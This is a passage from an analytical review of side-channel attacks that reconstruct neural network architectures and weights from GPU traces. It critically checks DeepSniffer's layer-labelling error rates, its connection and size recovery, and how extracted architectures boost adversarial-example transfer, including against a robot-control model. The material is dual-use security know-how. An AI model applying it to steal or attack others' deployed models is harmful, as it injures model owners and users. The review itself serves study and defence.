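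Additions are fairly easy to recognise from their measurements, but the ReLU after an addition looks much like batch normalisation. A labeller trained without ReLUs in that position would be unlikely to get all 16 right. The program therefore probably puts a ReLU after each addition, as ResNet does, even though the written description doesn't include it. If so, the program's addition blocks are close copies of ResNet's, which makes a ResNet an even less independent test.

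The standard networks differ from the training networks in length and in how they combine blocks, but the blocks are mostly similar. This may be why several standard networks were easier to label than the random graphs. The error rate was 0.017 on VGG19, compared with about 0.06 on random chains. But it was 0.144 on NASNet, whose blocks came from an automated search, compared with 0.10 on the most complex random graphs.

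Training a labeller on a type of block does not always make it accurate on real networks that use that block. Li and colleagues included ResNet and MobileNet blocks in their training networks, and their labellers that used duration and memory traffic had validation errors of only 3% to 4% at ImageNet size, but the same labellers performed poorly on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. The same generator produced the training and validation graphs, so a low validation error is weak evidence of accuracy on any other network.

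*Mercury* uses a much weaker prior. It says that its random networks may lack the relations between layers found in real designs, and predicts that its recurrent labeller will do better on real networks, where it could use those relations. That seems doubtful, because the labeller would first have to learn those relations by training on more realistic networks.

### Variety in topology and in size

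Hu and colleagues randomised both the topology (which blocks appear and how they connect) and the sizes of the layers. Varying the topology should keep the labeller from relying on one fixed order of layers, and varying the sizes should keep it from associating a layer type with one duration or number of bytes.

Topology affects how hard a trace is to label. Without memory addresses, the error rate on random graphs was about 0.06 for chains, 0.07 with shortcuts and 0.12 with both shortcuts and concatenations. With addresses, the rates were 0.06, 0.06 and 0.10. Complex graphs were harder even though the training set contained many of them.

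The case for varied sizes rests more on reasoning than on measurements. In the hand-generated graph, the first ReLU writes 65,536 bytes and the last writes 256, so a labeller can't recognise a ReLU by its size alone. Random sizes widen the range already found within a single network, but the fixed input size limits it. Li and colleagues trained a separate labeller for each of their two input sizes, whereas Maia and colleagues picked each network's input size from five options between 32 × 32 and 224 × 224.

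The existing results show that complex topologies are harder to label, but not how much varied topologies and varied sizes in the training set each help. Measuring that would require training one labeller on many topologies with fixed sizes and another on few topologies with many sizes, then testing both on the same data.

### Profiling each system again

Collecting traces takes most of the time. *Mercury* trained its labeller in about six GPU hours, but first recorded some 464,000 traces. *InferNet* used 36,000 inference runs to profile its 90 architectures on two GPUs. If *DeepSniffer* took ten seconds to build, run and record each network, its 8,500 networks would take about a day. Li and colleagues used a profiler that replays each kernel to measure it accurately, which adds to the time.

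The cost also recurs, because Li and colleagues state that training has to be done once for each new device. The full results of the test that Maia and colleagues ran on six graphics cards show how much this helps:

| Target card | Accuracy after training on the other five | Accuracy after training on all six |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 960 | 61.3% | 96.5% |
| MSI 1060 | 77.4% | 88.6% |
| MSI 1070 | 83.4% | 93.4% |
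| MSI 1080 | 87.1% | 91.7% |
| EVGA 1080 | 93.2% | 95.8% |
| GTX 1080 | 93.9% | 95.2% |

Including data from the target's card in the training set raised accuracy in every case, even though most of the data came from other cards. Using data from another 1080 instead worked nearly as well, so an observer may not need the exact card.

The *Mercury* results also suggest that a little data from each new condition can greatly reduce errors. When the researchers moved their power sensor to other places on the chip, the recurrent labeller's error rate rose from 0.14 to between 0.25 and 0.51. After they added 10% more traces from each of the five new places, the error rate fell to between 0.15 and 0.23.

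A new library version can also change which kernels run. Maia and colleagues treat the software version as part of the GPU's specification, but they kept it constant in their experiments, so their table doesn't show the effect of an upgrade. Hu and colleagues observed that TensorFlow and Caffe2 schedule kernels similarly to PyTorch and expect the method to work there, but their error rates all come from a single PyTorch setup. They also propose extending the training set and retraining when a target uses operations outside the original seven layer types.

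This need for matching software conflicts with DeepSniffer's assumption that the observer doesn't know what software the target runs. Such an observer would have to guess, or profile the graphs under every likely combination of software version and GPU model. Four software versions on three GPU models would require twelve rounds of profiling, or 102,000 recorded networks.

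## Accuracy on standard architectures

Hu and colleagues tested their labeller on well-known image networks that it had not seen in training. They scored its predictions with the layer error rate (LER), a measure borrowed from speech recognition:

$$\mathrm{LER} = \frac{ED(L, L^*)}{|L^*|}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted layer sequence, $L^*$ is the true sequence and $|L^*|$ is the number of layers in it. The edit distance $ED$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn $L$ into $L^*$. A perfect prediction has an LER of 0, and the LER can exceed 1 if the prediction is longer than the true sequence. For example, if the true sequence is "Conv, ReLU" and the labeller predicts "FC, Pool, Add", correcting the prediction takes two substitutions and a deletion, so the LER is 3/2.

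### Checking the ResNet-18 result

The 2020 paper prints one complete prediction, for ResNet-18, and gives its error rate as 0.032. The true sequence printed beside it has these parts:

| Part of the network | Layers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Conv, BN, ReLU, Pool | 4 |
| Four plain blocks | Conv, BN, ReLU, Conv, BN, Add, ReLU | 4 × 7 = 28 |
| Three blocks that shrink the feature map | Conv, BN, ReLU, Conv, BN, Conv, BN, Add, ReLU | 3 × 9 = 27 |
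| Last block | Conv, BN, ReLU, Conv, BN | 5 |
| Output | FC | 1 |

That makes 65 layers. The predicted sequence differs only in having an extra ReLU just before the final fully connected layer. This counts as one edit, so the LER is 1/65 = 0.015, about half the stated figure.

The printed prediction probably leaves out a second mistake. In a diagram of the same result, Hu and colleagues mark two errors, the extra ReLU and a batch normalisation missing from the start of the network. Their 2019 preprint describes the same two. Two errors in 65 layers give 0.031, close but not equal to 0.032. The printed "true" sequence is also incomplete, because a real ResNet-18 has an addition, a ReLU and an average pooling before its last layer. Including those three brings the total to 68 layers, and two errors then give 0.029.

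The preprint has a similar mismatch for ResNet-34. Its printed prediction contains two extra ReLUs in 124 layers, an LER of 0.016, but the stated rate is 0.040, which would take five errors. The figures may differ because the stated rates are averages over several traces, of which Hu and colleagues printed only one, but they don't say how many traces they recorded per network. Even by the higher figures, the labeller made about four errors or fewer per 100 layers on both networks.

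### Results on networks absent from training

The table lists the 2020 results. Hu and colleagues give only the rates. The layer counts come from the networks' published designs, and the last column is the rate multiplied by the layer count.

| Network | Memory addresses available | LER | Layers | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 0.020 | 18 | 0.4 |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | No | 0.017 | 58 | 1 |
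| ResNet34 | Yes | 0.040 | 124 | 5 |
| ResNet101 | Yes | 0.067 | 344 | 23 |
| ResNet152 | Yes | 0.068 | 514 | 35 |
| NASNet-Large | Yes | 0.144 | – | – |

The AlexNet LER of 0.020 is doubtful. A single layer error in AlexNet would give 0.056, so 0.020 is possible only as an average over several traces, most of them predicted without error. The 2019 preprint reports 0.020 for VGG16, which has 49 layers with batch normalisation, so a single error would give that figure. The 2020 table may therefore list the VGG16 result under AlexNet.

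The other differences between the two versions are small. The rates for VGG19 and the three ResNets are identical. NASNet-Large's rate rose from 0.132 in the preprint to 0.144 in the paper, without an explanation. Inception, which had a rate of 0.117 in the preprint, is missing from the later table.

The labeller's error on new random graphs, which was between 0.06 and 0.10 with memory addresses, is a baseline for judging how well it transfers to these architectures. Its error was lower on VGG19 and ResNet34 than on comparable random graphs, slightly higher on the two deeper ResNets, and higher on Inception and NASNet.

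The labeller transfers well to ResNets and VGG, but these are also the networks most similar to the random training graphs. It got roughly one layer in eight wrong on Inception and NASNet, which are a harder test. Two networks are too few to show how well it would do on an unfamiliar design.

### Which layers the labeller gets wrong

According to Hu and colleagues, the labeller sometimes misses or wrongly adds a batch normalisation or ReLU, but correctly identifies the more important convolutions, fully connected layers, additions and concatenations. The mistakes described above, two in ResNet-18 and two in ResNet-34, are consistent with this account.

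Four mistakes are little evidence for this claim, though. Batch normalisation and ReLU make up more than half of the layers in these networks, so even if every layer type were equally hard to label, there would be about a one in ten chance that all four mistakes involved one of these two types. The claim is believable mainly because the kernels of the two types have such similar measurements.

The LER also doesn't show how useful a prediction would be to an attacker, because it counts a missing convolution and an invented ReLU equally. A ResNet152 prediction with 35 surplus ReLUs would still be useful, but one with 35 missing convolutions would describe a substantially different network. Hu and colleagues don't list the 23 errors in ResNet101 or the errors in NASNet. Error rates for each layer type would show which kinds of errors occurred, but neither version of the paper includes them.

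### Why branching networks do worse

Hu and colleagues attribute the higher error on NASNet to its depth and complex connections. Depth alone is an unlikely cause, because the LER already divides by the number of layers and because ResNet152 has almost the same error rate as ResNet101 despite having about 50% more layers.

The rate rises between ResNet34 and ResNet101 and then levels off, possibly because the deeper versions share a different block design. ResNet34 uses pairs of 3 × 3 convolutions, while the deeper versions put each 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 convolutions. With the same number of input channels, a 1 × 1 filter needs a ninth of the multiplications for each output value, so its GPU kernel may look more like that of a batch normalisation or ReLU. Nobody has tested this explanation.

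Branches cause two further problems. The first is the misleading input/output ratio described earlier. Memory addresses help, but they reduced the error on random graphs with concatenations only from 0.12 to 0.10.

Second, the order of layers becomes less predictable. In a chain like VGG, a ReLU leads to a convolution, a pooling layer or a fully connected layer. At the end of a branch, the next layer in the trace could also be an addition, a concatenation or the start of an unrelated branch, so context is less useful for predicting its label.

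NASNet also contains separable convolutions, which split one convolution into two smaller ones that run back to back. The published rules for the training graphs don't allow two convolutions in a row. NASNet's error rate therefore reflects both branching and unfamiliar layer patterns, and the published results don't show how much each contributes.

### The noise test

To imitate imperfect measurements, Hu and colleagues added random noise to the read and write volumes of the validation graphs:

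| Noise | LER |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 0.09 |
| 15% | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.16 |

(The preprint's text and the 2020 paper both give the third level as 20%, not 15%.)

Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the labeller is not sensitive to noise is fair for noise levels up to 10%, but at 30% the error doubles, adding eight mistakes in a network of 100 layers.

The labeller probably stays accurate under moderate noise because additions and ReLUs have different ratios of data read to data written. An addition reads about twice as much as it writes, while a ReLU reads and writes the same amount. If noise changes each volume by up to 15%, the addition's ratio stays above 1.47 and the ReLU's below 1.36. The two ranges begin to overlap at about 17% noise. At 30%, the addition's ratio can fall to 1.08 and the ReLU's can rise to 1.86.

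The test leaves out missed kernels and misplaced boundaries. Suppose an observer recorded kernels 4 and 5 of the invented trace, an addition and a ReLU, as one kernel. That kernel would appear to run for 20 microseconds, read 2.39 MB and write 1.60 MB. CTC can give one kernel at most one label, so the prediction would contain at most four of the five layers. Its LER would be at least 0.20, higher than the average at 30% noise. Missing a kernel entirely would have the same effect on this trace, and would also shorten the dependency distance of any later kernel whose input came from before the gap.

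Systematic errors are another gap. If the target's GPU runs at a lower clock speed than the training GPU, all its compute-heavy kernels take longer. The labeller can partly compensate for random noise by using neighbouring kernels, because noise pushes some measurements up and others down, but it can't do this when the whole trace shifts in one direction.

### Rebuilt labellers on newer GPUs

DeepSniffer's results come from a K40, a GPU released in 2013. The labellers that Li and colleagues rebuilt in 2021 used traces from two newer GPUs. An earlier table gave their error rates for ImageNet-sized networks on the RTX 3090. For random CIFAR-10-sized networks on the GTX 1660, the rates were:

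| LSTM cells | Duration only | Duration and memory traffic | Also cache counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.095 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| 96 | 0.121 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| 128 | 0.126 | 0.045 | 0.008 |
| 256 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.013 |
| 512 | 0.098 | 0.074 | 0.000 |

As on the RTX 3090, cache counters matter far more than the width of the LSTM. With duration and memory traffic, the error ranges from 0.023 to 0.100 but shows no trend with the size of the network, so the differences look more like variation between training runs.

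Averaging over the five sizes makes the two GPUs easier to compare:

| Measurements | GTX 1660, CIFAR-10 size | RTX 3090, ImageNet size |
|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 0.103 | 0.269 |
| Duration and memory traffic | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| Also cache counters | 0.006 | 0.002 |

The low error of labellers using duration and memory traffic on the RTX 3090 did not carry over to VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. Labellers using duration alone, already poor on random networks, also performed poorly on these three. Li and colleagues give no error rates for either set of labellers on these networks. They kept only three labellers for them, all of which used cache counters and had near-zero error.

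The poor results probably come from the measurements, because the labellers with cache counters had the same kind of LSTM and the same training networks and CTC loss. It is plausible that a labeller with weaker measurements has to rely more on the layer order of its training graphs, and that this order is a poor guide to a real network. Cache counters apparently identify each kernel well enough for order to matter less.

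This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.017 error rate that DeepSniffer achieved on VGG19, also using only duration and memory traffic. But the two experiments used different GPUs, software and labels, so their error rates are not directly comparable. Compilation may cause some of the errors, since *Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks* reports that earlier learned methods have difficulty converging on optimised networks.

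Another group had better results on small standard networks. The labeller in *NeuroUnlock* averages the outputs of five LSTMs with 64 to 512 cells. Its inputs are duration, memory traffic and cache counters from an RTX 2080 Ti. *DNN-Alias*, by the same researchers, used a similar labeller trained on 5,000 random networks. It reports an average LER of 0.05 on unprotected CIFAR-10-sized versions of standard designs such as VGG and ResNet. The generator started each random network with 4 to 12 convolutions and replaced some of them with ResNet or MobileNet blocks. ResNet-32 has 31 convolutions, so the labeller could evidently handle networks longer than most of its training examples.

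All three studies took their measurements from a profiler, as DeepSniffer did. They show that the labelling method works on GPUs from around 2020 if the measurements are nearly perfect and include the caches.

### A test with real signals in 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun DeepSniffer's labeller on current hardware and software. The closest recent result uses a different signal and labeller. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded radio emissions from five NVIDIA RTX 30 and 40 series GPUs, usually with an antenna one metre away.

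Their labeller is a transformer that assigns a layer type to each tenth of a millisecond of signal. The researchers first trained it on memory traffic from 2,300 architectures, which a profiler can record and label automatically. They then fine-tuned it on radio signals from another 260 architectures and tested it on 260 more. Like Maia and colleagues, they ran 64 to 784 images at once, so each layer lasted longer.

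Xiao and colleagues score the predicted layer sequences by normalised Levenshtein distance, which has the same formula as the LER. Their figures are averages over variants of each design.

| Architecture | Error rate |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.046 |
| VGG | 0.079 |
| BERT (a language model) | 0.093 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.20 |

As with DeepSniffer, chains are easiest and ResNets get harder as they get deeper. But the errors are much larger, and the error for ResNet-101 is three times what DeepSniffer reported. Much of the increase is probably due to the signal, which is noisier and doesn't mark where a kernel starts or ends. The average error over all test networks was 0.14. An earlier method, designed for a sensor next to the GPU's power cable, had an error of 0.49 when the researchers retrained it on the same radio signals.

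The labeller assigned the right layer type to 97.6% of the time steps, but long layers dominate that figure, as they did for the magnetic signal. Accuracy was lowest for batch normalisation, addition, fully connected layers and average pooling.

The 2026 study is a weaker test of transfer than DeepSniffer's. Its 260 test architectures were new to the labeller, but they came from the same pool as the training ones, a mix of random networks and altered versions of AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and BERT. The labeller had therefore probably trained on close relatives of every network in the table, whereas DeepSniffer labelled ResNet after training only on random graphs. The 2026 study gives stronger evidence about measurement, because its signals came from outside the computer and not from a profiler.

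### What Hu and colleagues argued but did not test

Hu and colleagues make broader claims for DeepSniffer than their error rates support.

| Claim | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|
| It works on image networks absent from training | Error rates for six networks |
| It tolerates noisy measurements | Random noise on random graphs |
| It works on any network built from PyTorch's basic operations | Argument from the way the training graphs are built |
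| It extends to TensorFlow and Caffe2 | An observation that both schedule kernels in a similar way |
| It works on networks with lower-precision numbers | Argument that kernel scheduling stays much the same |
| It works with measurements from a real memory bus | Emulation with performance counters |

The claim about lower precision is plausible for the method but doubtful for a labeller that has already been trained. Storing values as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers cuts every feature map to a quarter of its size. The ratios between layers would stay the same, but the read and write volumes would all fall, and the GPU might run different kernels. An attacker would probably have to record new training traces at the lower precision.

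The same goes for TensorFlow and Caffe2. Similar scheduling means layers run in a predictable order, which the method needs. But a convolution in TensorFlow may produce different kernels from one in PyTorch, so a labeller trained on one framework could still fail on the other. Hu and colleagues left mobile GPUs to future work.

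## From layer sequence to full architecture, and what it is used for

After labelling the layers, Hu and colleagues get the connections from memory addresses and the sizes from the amount of data each ReLU reads.

### Finding the connections

During inference, a GPU reads the input image and the weights but never changes them. Feature maps are different, because one layer writes them and a later layer reads them back. If a layer reads an address that an earlier layer wrote, a feature map has probably passed between the two. The algorithm looks for such addresses and then repairs gaps:

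```
for each layer i in the layer sequence:
    for each earlier layer j:
        if i read any address that j wrote:
            connect j to i
for each layer except the last:
    if no later layer reads its output:
        connect it to the next layer in the sequence
```

The repair step is necessary because if a feature map is still in the GPU's cache when the next layer needs it, the read never reaches the memory bus, and the layer that wrote the map seems to have no successor. The next layer in the sequence is a sensible guess for the missing successor, since data rarely stays in the cache for long.

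The invented example below is a ResNet block, with a letter for each area of memory.

| Layer | Reads from memory | Writes | Input found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pooling | – | A | – |
| 2. Convolution | A | B | Layer 1 |
| 3. Batch normalisation | B | C | Layer 2 |
| 4. ReLU | C | D | Layer 3 |
| 5. Convolution | D | E | Layer 4 |
| 6. Batch normalisation | Nothing (E is in the cache) | F | Layer 5, by repair |
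| 7. Addition | F and A | G | Layers 6 and 1 |
| 8. ReLU | G | H | Layer 7 |

The addition reads area A, which reveals the shortcut from the pooling layer. Shortcuts are among the easiest connections to see because the addition has to read the old feature map from main memory. By the time it runs, several other layers have used the cache, and NVIDIA's libraries favour keeping weights there over feature maps.

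The repair step detects only layers without a successor. Suppose layer 2 had read area A from the cache. The pooling layer would still have a visible successor, the addition, so the algorithm would leave layer 2 without an input. A similar check for layers without inputs would detect this.

Memory reuse is another problem, because software often stores a new feature map where an old one used to be. If areas B and F were the same memory, the addition would appear to take input from layer 2 as well as layer 6. Connecting each read only to the most recent write would prevent this, but the published rule compares a layer with every earlier layer.

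The rule works even if the address record has large gaps. A feature map of 56 × 56 × 64 four-byte values crosses the memory bus in about 25,000 transfers of 32 bytes. An observer who recorded a random tenth of the writes and a random tenth of the reads would still see about 250 addresses in both, and one shared address is enough. Hua and colleagues' attack on accelerator chips, by contrast, needed all the traffic. The rule does require knowing which kernels belong to which layer, and CTC labels show this only roughly.

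Without memory addresses, an observer can only connect each layer to the next, which gives the correct architecture for a chain like VGG. In the block above, however, the addition's other input could be the output of any layer from 1 to 5, because all five outputs have the same size. Someone familiar with ResNets would guess layer 1, but timing or traffic totals would not confirm it.

Hu and colleagues show only one reconstructed network, ResNet-18, and give no error rate for the connections. The evidence for this step is therefore much weaker than for labelling.

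### Estimating the sizes

Almost none of a ReLU's input is in the cache, so dividing the number of bytes it reads by four gives approximately the number of values in its input, which is the same as the number in its output. The method uses this number as the output size of the layer before the ReLU and the input size of the next convolution or fully connected layer. Where branches meet, it calculates the output size from the input sizes. In their 2019 preprint, Hu and colleagues also use traffic on the PCIe bus to get the sizes of the network's first input and last output, which match the sizes of the copied image and the returned result.

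The ReLU rule fails near the end of a network, where feature maps are small enough to stay in the cache. For fully connected layers, Hu and colleagues instead use the layer's own read volume, which presumably works because the layer has to read all its weights. For example, a layer that has 512 inputs and reads 512,000 weights must have 1,000 neurons.

Hu and colleagues put the accuracy of the estimated sizes at up to 98% for most layer types. The sizes they print for ResNet-18 are mostly closer than that:

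| True feature map | True number of values | Estimates | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 803,008 | 192 |
| 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 200,968 | 264 |
| 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 | 100,544 and 100,616 | 192 and 264 |
| 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 | 50,368 and 50,440 | 192 and 264 |
| 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 25,280 and 25,352 | 192 and 264 |

Every estimate is too high by either 192 or 264 values, regardless of the feature map's size. This looks like a fixed overhead from running a kernel, such as fetching its instructions, rather than random error. Subtracting it would make the estimates almost exact, at least with measurements from a profiler.

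### One total, several shapes

The harder problem is to split the total into height, width and channels. For a convolution with filters of size $K \times K$, padding $P$ and stride $S$, the sizes must satisfy

$$H_{\text{out}} = \left\lfloor \frac{H_{\text{in}} + 2P - K}{S} \right\rfloor + 1, \qquad H_{\text{out}} \times W_{\text{out}} \times C_{\text{out}} = \frac{O}{N}$$

where $O$ is the estimated number of output values and $N$ is the number of images in the batch. Hu and colleagues assume that height and width are equal.

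No square feature map larger than 2 × 2 has exactly the estimated 200,968 values, so one has to look for plausible shapes with totals close to it. The true total of 200,704 fits both 64 channels of 56 × 56 and 256 channels of 28 × 28.

Knowing the neighbouring layers doesn't settle the matter. ResNet-18 starts with a 224 × 224 image, a convolution with 7 × 7 filters and a pooling layer that halves the height and width. Three different strides for that convolution give the same two totals, 802,816 values before pooling and 200,704 after it:

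| Stride | After the convolution | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 × 224 × 16 | 112 × 112 × 16 |
| 2 (correct) | 112 × 112 × 64 | 56 × 56 × 64 |
| 4 | 56 × 56 × 256 | 28 × 28 × 256 |

Hu and colleagues assume a stride of one because it is common, but that gives the wrong row for this layer. The filter size is ambiguous too. A convolution with a stride of one keeps a 56 × 56 map the same size if it has 1 × 1 filters and no padding, 3 × 3 filters and a padding of one, or 5 × 5 filters and a padding of two. Hu and colleagues pick at random from the combinations that satisfy the equations and don't try to find the true sizes.

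The trace contains more information than these equations use. Suppose the next layer is a convolution with 3 × 3 filters that keeps the number of channels the same. It needs 116 million multiplications and 0.15 MB of weights with 64 channels, but 462 million multiplications and 2.4 MB of weights with 256. The layer's duration and read volume should make the two cases fairly easy to distinguish.

### Learning the sizes from examples

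Li and colleagues use such measurements to train random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They recorded about 50,000 convolutions with different numbers of channels and trained one forest to predict the number of input channels and another to predict the number of output channels. They measure error as the sum of the two relative errors. If a layer has 64 input and 128 output channels and the forests predict 62 and 132, the error is 2/64 + 4/128 = 0.06. The table gives the average errors on validation data with 100 trees.

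| Measurements | 32 × 32 images, GTX 1660 | 224 × 224 images, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration only | 0.462 | 0.160 |
| Duration and memory traffic | 0.059 | 0.040 |
| Also cache counters | 0.014 | 0.023 |

Prediction accuracy depends mostly on memory traffic and hardly on the number of trees. Each forest handles one layer at a time, but one layer's output channels are the next layer's input channels, so the two predictions can be checked against each other. When they disagree, Li and colleagues average them.

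Their forests don't predict stride, filter size or padding, which they say rarely change. Stride and filter size do change in ResNet-18, one of their test networks, where 7 of the 20 convolutions have a stride of two and 4 have filters that aren't 3 × 3. The results also apply only to networks whose owners haven't deliberately falsified the sizes.

The two approaches would work well together, because the ReLU's traffic gives an accurate total but not the shape, and the forest gives an approximate number of channels. The candidates in the table of strides have 16, 64 and 256 channels, so even a prediction that was 30% off would identify the right one. Dividing 200,704 by 64 then gives 3,136, which is 56 × 56.

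### Using the architecture to fool the target

Hu and colleagues tested whether an extracted architecture helps to create adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person can barely see but that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker without access to the target's weights can train a substitute model, create the images against it, and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the target.

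The target was ResNet-18. The researchers took 1,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of ten classes, and tried to make the target assign each image to a particular wrong class. Some of these classes were similar to the correct one and others were very different. The researchers created each image against four substitutes at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Only the choice of substitutes differed between the tests:

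| Four substitute models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and a DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Four VGG networks | 18.1% |
| Four DenseNets | 25.5% |
| ResNet-34, 50, 101 and 152 | 43% |
| Four versions of the extracted architecture | 75.9% |

The four extracted versions had the same layers and connections but different sizes, and none matched the sizes of the real ResNet-18. They also contained the two labelling mistakes described earlier. Evidently, an attacker can benefit from an inexact architecture.

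The 43% is as important as the 75.9% because identifying a family is much easier than reconstructing every layer. It measures how much an attacker gains from knowing only that the target is some kind of ResNet. That knowledge provides between 35% and 46% of the total improvement over the unrelated substitutes. A more detailed test on one pair of classes also suggests that the family matters. Random sets of four substitutes succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every set that exceeded 20% included a ResNet.

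The experiment also lacks an important comparison with newly trained standard ResNet-18s. An attacker who recognised the target could use the published design and skip the extraction. Extraction is most useful against an unpublished architecture, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one.

The extracted networks may have done well partly because they were shallow, which would explain some of the gap between 43% and 75.9%. All four ResNets in the comparison are deeper than the target, and three of them use a different block design. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of attacks on commercial image-recognition services, discusses evidence that simpler substitutes can work better and that a substitute's depth matters.

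With 1,000 images, random sampling adds only about three percentage points of uncertainty to each rate. More uncertainty comes from using one target, one method of creating the images and one set of trained substitutes per row.

### Does a similar architecture still help?

Later studies of transfer give mixed answers, and none appears to have repeated the test with architectures extracted from a side channel.

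The result can depend on how the attacker creates the images. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared changing an image in many small steps with changing it in one step, using networks from the ResNet, DenseNet and VGG families. The many-step method usually worked much better, especially when the substitute and the target had similar architectures. But the one-step method worked better for images made against a VGG and tested on a ResNet or DenseNet. Similarity can therefore appear more important when the attacker uses a many-step method.

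Substitutes with the same architecture can also perform differently. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) trained two with the same data and training algorithm but different random starting weights, and tested them against 100 target models. The two substitutes had noticeably different success rates. Hu and colleagues' 75.9% could therefore change if someone trained the same four architectures again.

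How the attacker trains the substitute also matters. Training a network on adversarial examples is normally a defence, but in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), substitutes trained this way produced more effective attacks than ordinary ones, both within and between convolutional networks and vision transformers. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the choice of substitute can raise success rates so much that one commonly used test can overestimate how well attacks transfer.

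*BlackboxBench* (2023), a large comparison of attacks, concludes that similarity between architectures does not reliably predict transfer. It proposes comparing the kinds of changes that fool each model instead. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that combining different types of substitutes mattered more than which convolutional network was used. This is hard to reconcile with the test by Hu and colleagues, where the most varied set did worst. The 2025 method also changes how the attacker trains and uses the substitutes, so a better method may reduce the need to know the architecture.

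The clearest recent evidence that attacks transfer better from similar substitutes comes from robots. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested three substitutes against OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. With images made against OpenVLA's direct ancestor, the robot's success rate was 33% to 41%, depending on the attack. Images made against a substitute with the same language component but a different image component were less effective, and the robot succeeded 44% to 45% of the time. An unrelated substitute did little better than a random pattern. But a direct ancestor resembles the target in both weights and architecture, so this test can't separate their effects.

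A similar architecture probably helps an attacker in many cases, but how much it helped in the ResNet-18 experiment is a poor guide to how much it would help against other targets.

### From an architecture to a copied model

Describing a network's architecture takes far less information than listing its weights. ResNet-18 has 68 layers with a few sizes for each, but about 11 million weights. Training the same architecture from scratch produces different weights. *Hermes* could copy whole networks only because the weights crossed the PCIe bus unencrypted.

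Without such access, an observer has to infer the weights from physical effects such as power use or electromagnetic radiation. The usual method is correlation power analysis, which comes from attacks on encryption. The analyst tries different values for one weight, predicts how the power use would vary over many known inputs for each value, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measurements. The analyst has to know the architecture first to tell which calculation each weight belongs to.

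In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer convolutional network, using a probe held close to the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA computer. They chose inputs so that only one weight at a time affected the result they measured. This was the first such recovery for Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication. The researchers say that extracting a full model is still a challenge, largely because of the computation it would take.

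A November 2026 paper suggests that the challenge is greater than earlier work implied. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, gave a simulated attacker the exact architecture and measurements without any noise. Under those conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal an encryption key for AES, a standard cipher. Neural networks needed far more, even when the aim was only a copy with the same accuracy:

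| Network | Layers with weights | Weights | Traces for a copy of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights, so depth seems to matter more than size. Copying a network exactly is even harder. Some of the smallest network's weights were still wrong after 150,000 traces. The attempt on ResNet-18 failed near the end of the network, after about 2,400 GPU-hours costing more than $5,000.

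One reason is rounding. The networks used 16-bit numbers, which can represent only values 1/128 apart between 8 and 16. Adding either 0.002 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 therefore leaves it at 8, so two similar weights can't be distinguished from the total. Another reason is that the data becomes less varied in deeper layers. If an input to a fully connected layer is always zero, its weight never affects the result and so can't be recovered.

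Noise makes the attack much harder. Qaiss and colleagues estimated a realistic noise level from an earlier attack on real hardware and applied it to a trained EfficientNet-B0. With 12 million traces, they recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer and under 2% in the second.

These results don't contradict *Kraken*, which attacked one layer, chose its inputs and used whole-number weights, which are less affected by rounding. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test whole-number arithmetic, so networks that use it may be easier to copy.

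Even an imperfect copy of a network's weights can help an attacker in ways that the architecture alone does not. In the noise-free simulation, the copy of the small network made from 5,000 traces worked about as well as the original for creating adversarial examples, and better than a substitute trained from scratch. Recovering only the early layers also helped, because the attacker could keep them and retrain the rest, which took less data and gave better transfer than starting with no weights.

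Many applications now use a public model that the owner has adapted with further training. *InferNet* argues that this reduces the need to extract weights, because an attacker who identifies the public model can download most of them. The adapted weights remain secret, but with LoRA, a common training method, they are only a small set added to the public model. Horvath and colleagues point to these as a more realistic target for physical attacks than a whole language model.

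Even that is far off, as their own test on a language model shows. They measured radiation from an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, from a metre away and through glass. They tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices, assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among 5,106 candidates.

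## Compiled models and transformers

DeepSniffer's published results all come from networks that PyTorch ran one layer at a time. Owners often compile a network first to make inference faster. A compiler rewrites the graph and generates new GPU code, so many of the cuDNN kernels a labeller was trained on may never appear in the trace. Most research on this problem uses TVM, an open-source compiler that accepts networks from several frameworks. Operator fusion, which merges several layers into one kernel, is the change that matters most for a trace.

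### One block before and after fusion

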